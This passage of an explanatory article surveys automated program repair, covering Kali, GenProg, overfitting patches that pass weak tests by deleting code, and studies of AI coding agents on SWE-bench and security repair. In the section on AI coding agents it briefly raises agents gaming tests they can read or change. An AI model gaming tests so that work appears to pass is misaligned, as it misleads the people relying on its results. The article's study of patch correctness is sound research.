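Kali keeps the 500 highest-ranked statements, whichever files they are in. It tries every forced branch first, then every inserted return, then every removal, and follows the ranking only within each group. In the coupon program, it would therefore start with the `if`, even though it ranks last. Making the condition always true leaves the price at −5, but making it always false lets all four tests pass, so Kali would accept a patch that disables coupons.

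### Results on the 105 defects

Qi and colleagues ran Kali with the repaired test scripts. Because the libtiff scripts were still incomplete, the researchers also inspected Kali's libtiff output by hand. They rejected seven patches that had passed the scripts and kept five.

For the defects it patched, Kali had between 737 and 1,699 candidates to try, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier tools. It usually found a patch within tens of minutes, though times ranged from 2.4 minutes to almost four hours. When none of its candidates was a plausible patch, Kali tried them all in less than seven hours. It also searches the whole program, whereas GenProg, and presumably RSRepair and AE, need a developer to specify which source file to patch.

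Kali found a plausible patch for every defect for which GenProg or RSRepair had found one. It missed three defects that AE had patched with changes other than deletions, and it patched three that AE had missed.

Two of Kali's three correct patches removed php's obsolete length check and python's two-digit years, as GenProg's had. (In their text, Qi and colleagues list the php defect with the question marks instead of the length check, but their results table shows that Kali found no patch for that defect.) The third fixed a php defect that GenProg and AE had not patched, in which php lost the result of joining two pieces of text if the first was empty. Kali forced the program to take the branch that joined them properly, which had the same effect as the developers' fix.

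The comparison is not entirely fair to the earlier tools. Their searches stopped when a faulty test harness accepted a patch, while Kali kept searching until a patch passed the repaired checks. With the same checks, GenProg might have found plausible patches for more than 18 defects. Qi and colleagues also designed Kali after studying which patches had passed on these same defects. But neither point improves GenProg's record on correct patches, because it produced no new correct patches when they reran it with better tests.

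### Kali as a diagnostic tool

Kali's patches were wrong for 24 of the 27 defects, and Qi and colleagues do not recommend Kali or any of the earlier tools for fixing programs. They suggest that developers instead use Kali's patches to locate and understand defects. A deletion that makes a failing test pass shows which functionality is involved and how the defect affects it.

To support this, they compared the 24 incorrect patches with the developers' fixes:

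- 13 changed the same line as the developers.
- Five changed the same function, 10 to 119 lines away.
- Five changed a different function that was connected to the developers' fix, for example because both handled the same data.
- One, for lighttpd's unknown configuration settings, gave no useful information.

In some cases, Kali deleted code that the developers had instead put inside an `if` statement so that it ran only when appropriate. Kali's patches are easier to read than GenProg's because each is a single edit to the original source code. But Qi and colleagues did not test whether developers find defects faster with Kali's help.

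### Judging patches with independent tests

Qi and colleagues had to judge by hand what each patch did. Smith, Barr and colleagues, including GenProg co-author Claire Le Goues, instead used a second test suite in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They say a patch overfits if it passes the tests that guided the repair but fails independent ones. The term comes from machine learning, where a system overfits when it fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones.

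This method needs programs small enough to test thoroughly. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written one test suite from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers used the tool KLEE to generate another that covered every branch of the instructor's solution. They gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and judged the resulting patches with the tests KLEE generated.

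GenProg patched 466 of the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, and RSRepair patched 444. The median patch passed only 75% of the independent tests for both tools, and 50% for AE. When a program had already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to repair the program.

Smith and colleagues also repeated the repairs with a quarter, half and three quarters of the instructor's tests, and found that the tools produced better patches when they had more tests. In the MIT reruns, GenProg found no patches when it was given better tests. The two results are compatible because Smith and colleagues measured the quality only of patches the tools found, and a stronger test suite can make patches both better and rarer.

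In one example, a student's function for finding the median of three numbers returned nothing for 8, 2 and 6. GenProg, this time guided by KLEE's tests, changed the function so that it nearly always returned the third number if the second was smaller than the first. The patched function passed all six tests, half of which contained repeated numbers. But for 6, 2 and 8 it returns 8, while the student's version correctly returned 6. A patch can therefore overfit by rearranging code as well as by deleting it, and the percentages of tests passed do not show how often each happened.

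The students' own fixes overfitted too, and the difference between their fixes and the tools' was not statistically significant. But the students were beginners and could see only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. The study's main limitation is that results from such small programs may not apply to large ones.

### Real bugs in Java

Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, tested larger programs. They used 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in widely used open-source Java projects. Because GenProg and Kali work only on C programs, they wrote Java versions, jGenProg and jKali. They also ran their own tool, Nopol, which repairs or adds the conditions that control whether code runs.

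The three tools produced 84 patches for 47 bugs. One researcher judged each patch against the developers' fix, then reviewed the judgment with a colleague. They labelled a patch "unknown" if they disagreed or lacked the expertise to decide.

| Tool | Patches | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
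| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

Only 13% of the patches were definitely correct. Martinez and colleagues identified 21 bugs whose tests were so weak that a tool could pass them by removing code. Other patches were tailored to the test data. If a failing test used a 2 × 2 matrix, for example, a patch might work only for matrices of that size. These projects used modern testing tools, so the problem was not limited to the C programs in GenProg's benchmark or their old test scripts.

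The experiment was also more favorable to GenProg's method than the MIT study was. jGenProg produced five correct patches and jKali produced one. Four of jGenProg's five were for bugs that neither jKali nor Nopol repaired correctly. One of these patches added a missing argument to a function call and was identical to the developers' own. The finding that GenProg's patches were no better than Kali's therefore may not hold outside the C benchmark. However, the number of correct patches is small, and jGenProg is a new implementation that may not perform like the original.

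### Code removal in failed builds

Both benchmarks consist of defects that researchers selected. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) tested jKali on failures from everyday development. The study started with 14,132 failed builds from Java projects that automatically build and test their software after every change. The researchers kept the builds that had exactly one failing or crashing test and whose failure they could reproduce, which left 1,918.

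jKali found a plausible patch for 52 of them, or 2.7%. Kali had patched 26% of the defects in the C benchmark, and Ginelli and colleagues suggest that small or selective benchmarks had exaggerated how often removing code satisfies the tests. They then investigated why each of the 52 patches passed:

| Reason | Builds |
|---|---|
| The patch was correct | 2 |
| The tests were too weak | 24 |
| The test itself was wrong | 9 |
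| The patch stopped the failing check from running | 6 |
| The test failed only intermittently | 11 |

One test was wrong because a developer had changed a program to trim its output but had not updated the test. jKali removed the trimming, which satisfied the outdated test and undid the developer's work. In another build, a test checked a property of a data record only if the property was present. jKali deleted the line that added the property, so the check never ran. Similarly, the php fault in GenProg's harness let a patch pass by disabling the check on it.

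The researchers looked up how developers had dealt with the same 52 failures. The developers had corrected the test or its data in 19 cases. In six, they had removed code or reversed an earlier change, but only two of jKali's patches had the same effect as the developers' fix. In eight others, they had changed the program in some other way, and no fix was available for the remaining 19.

These results support using Kali for diagnosis, but with a different emphasis from that of Qi and colleagues. jKali's patches overlapped with the developers' changes in only four of the 14 cases where developers had changed the program, so they were a poor guide to where the repair belonged. They were more useful for finding problems with the tests, because flaws in the tests had let all 50 incorrect patches pass.

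### AI coding agents

GenProg and Kali can make only a few kinds of edit. An AI coding agent uses a language model to read a description of a problem, explore the program and write a patch of any kind. SWE-bench, a common test for such agents, consists of real issues from open-source Python projects. As in GenProg's benchmark, each issue comes with at least one negative test and, usually, several positive ones. Unlike GenProg, agents do not see the tests used to evaluate their patches.

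*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines plausible patches from three systems using PatchDiff, which generates tests that distinguish a patch from the developers' fix. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the patches on average, though a difference is not necessarily an error. According to a later review, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers manually checked 77 of the flagged patches, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and were uncertain about 51. They also ran all of the projects' own tests, some of which SWE-bench leaves out, and 68 of the 877 patches (8%) failed.

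Faulty acceptance checks also persist. According to the same review, another project, UTBoost, corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. This correction alone changed the verdict on 64 patches in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another, overlapping version.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had screened for quality. They generated tests for code that the existing ones did not exercise. They also created incorrect patches that passed the tests and then added tests that caught them, much as Qi and colleagues had written tests to expose GenProg's patches. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. These figures do not show how many of the rejected patches had deleted functionality.

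METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses human judgment instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted.

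That half is not comparable with the MIT study's error rate, because maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, for breaking other code, or just for poor code quality, and deletion was not a separate category. The agents also could not revise their work after feedback, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so current agents may do better.

Wrong patches from these agents seem to have different causes from GenProg's. GenProg had only the tests to guide it. A SWE-bench agent has a written description of the problem, but it may misunderstand the description, overlook a case or write code that the maintainers don't want. It can't tailor its patch to the tests because it hasn't seen them. An agent that can read or change its own tests has more opportunity to game them, but SWE-bench scores don't measure such gaming.

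Security repair is closer to GenProg's situation, because removing a feature can stop an attack that depends on it. *SoK* (2026) covers the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that automatically find and patch vulnerabilities. Reviewers checked patches that had passed all automatic validation, and found errors in 20 of 53 from one baseline agent and 26 of 57 from another. Some of these patches had changed the program's intended behaviour, including one that produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Most of the competition systems covered had lower error rates. The more accurate ones ran extra attacks or random inputs against the patched program, or had a language model review the patch.

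Two other studies counted or described patches that stopped an attack but broke normal use. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers vulnerabilities in software that relies on language models. Depending on the agent, 11.3% to 24.8% of failed repairs passed the security test but broke legitimate functionality. This category includes any kind of damage, so the share of deletions is unknown.

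*PATCHEVAL* (2025) gives a clear example of a deletion. A program stored the results of login checks under a key made from the username and password, and an attacker could exploit this to log in without valid credentials. A language model's patch removed the password from the key, which blocked the known attack but also broke normal logins. The patch would have passed if the attack test had been the only check, but it failed the program's ordinary unit tests.
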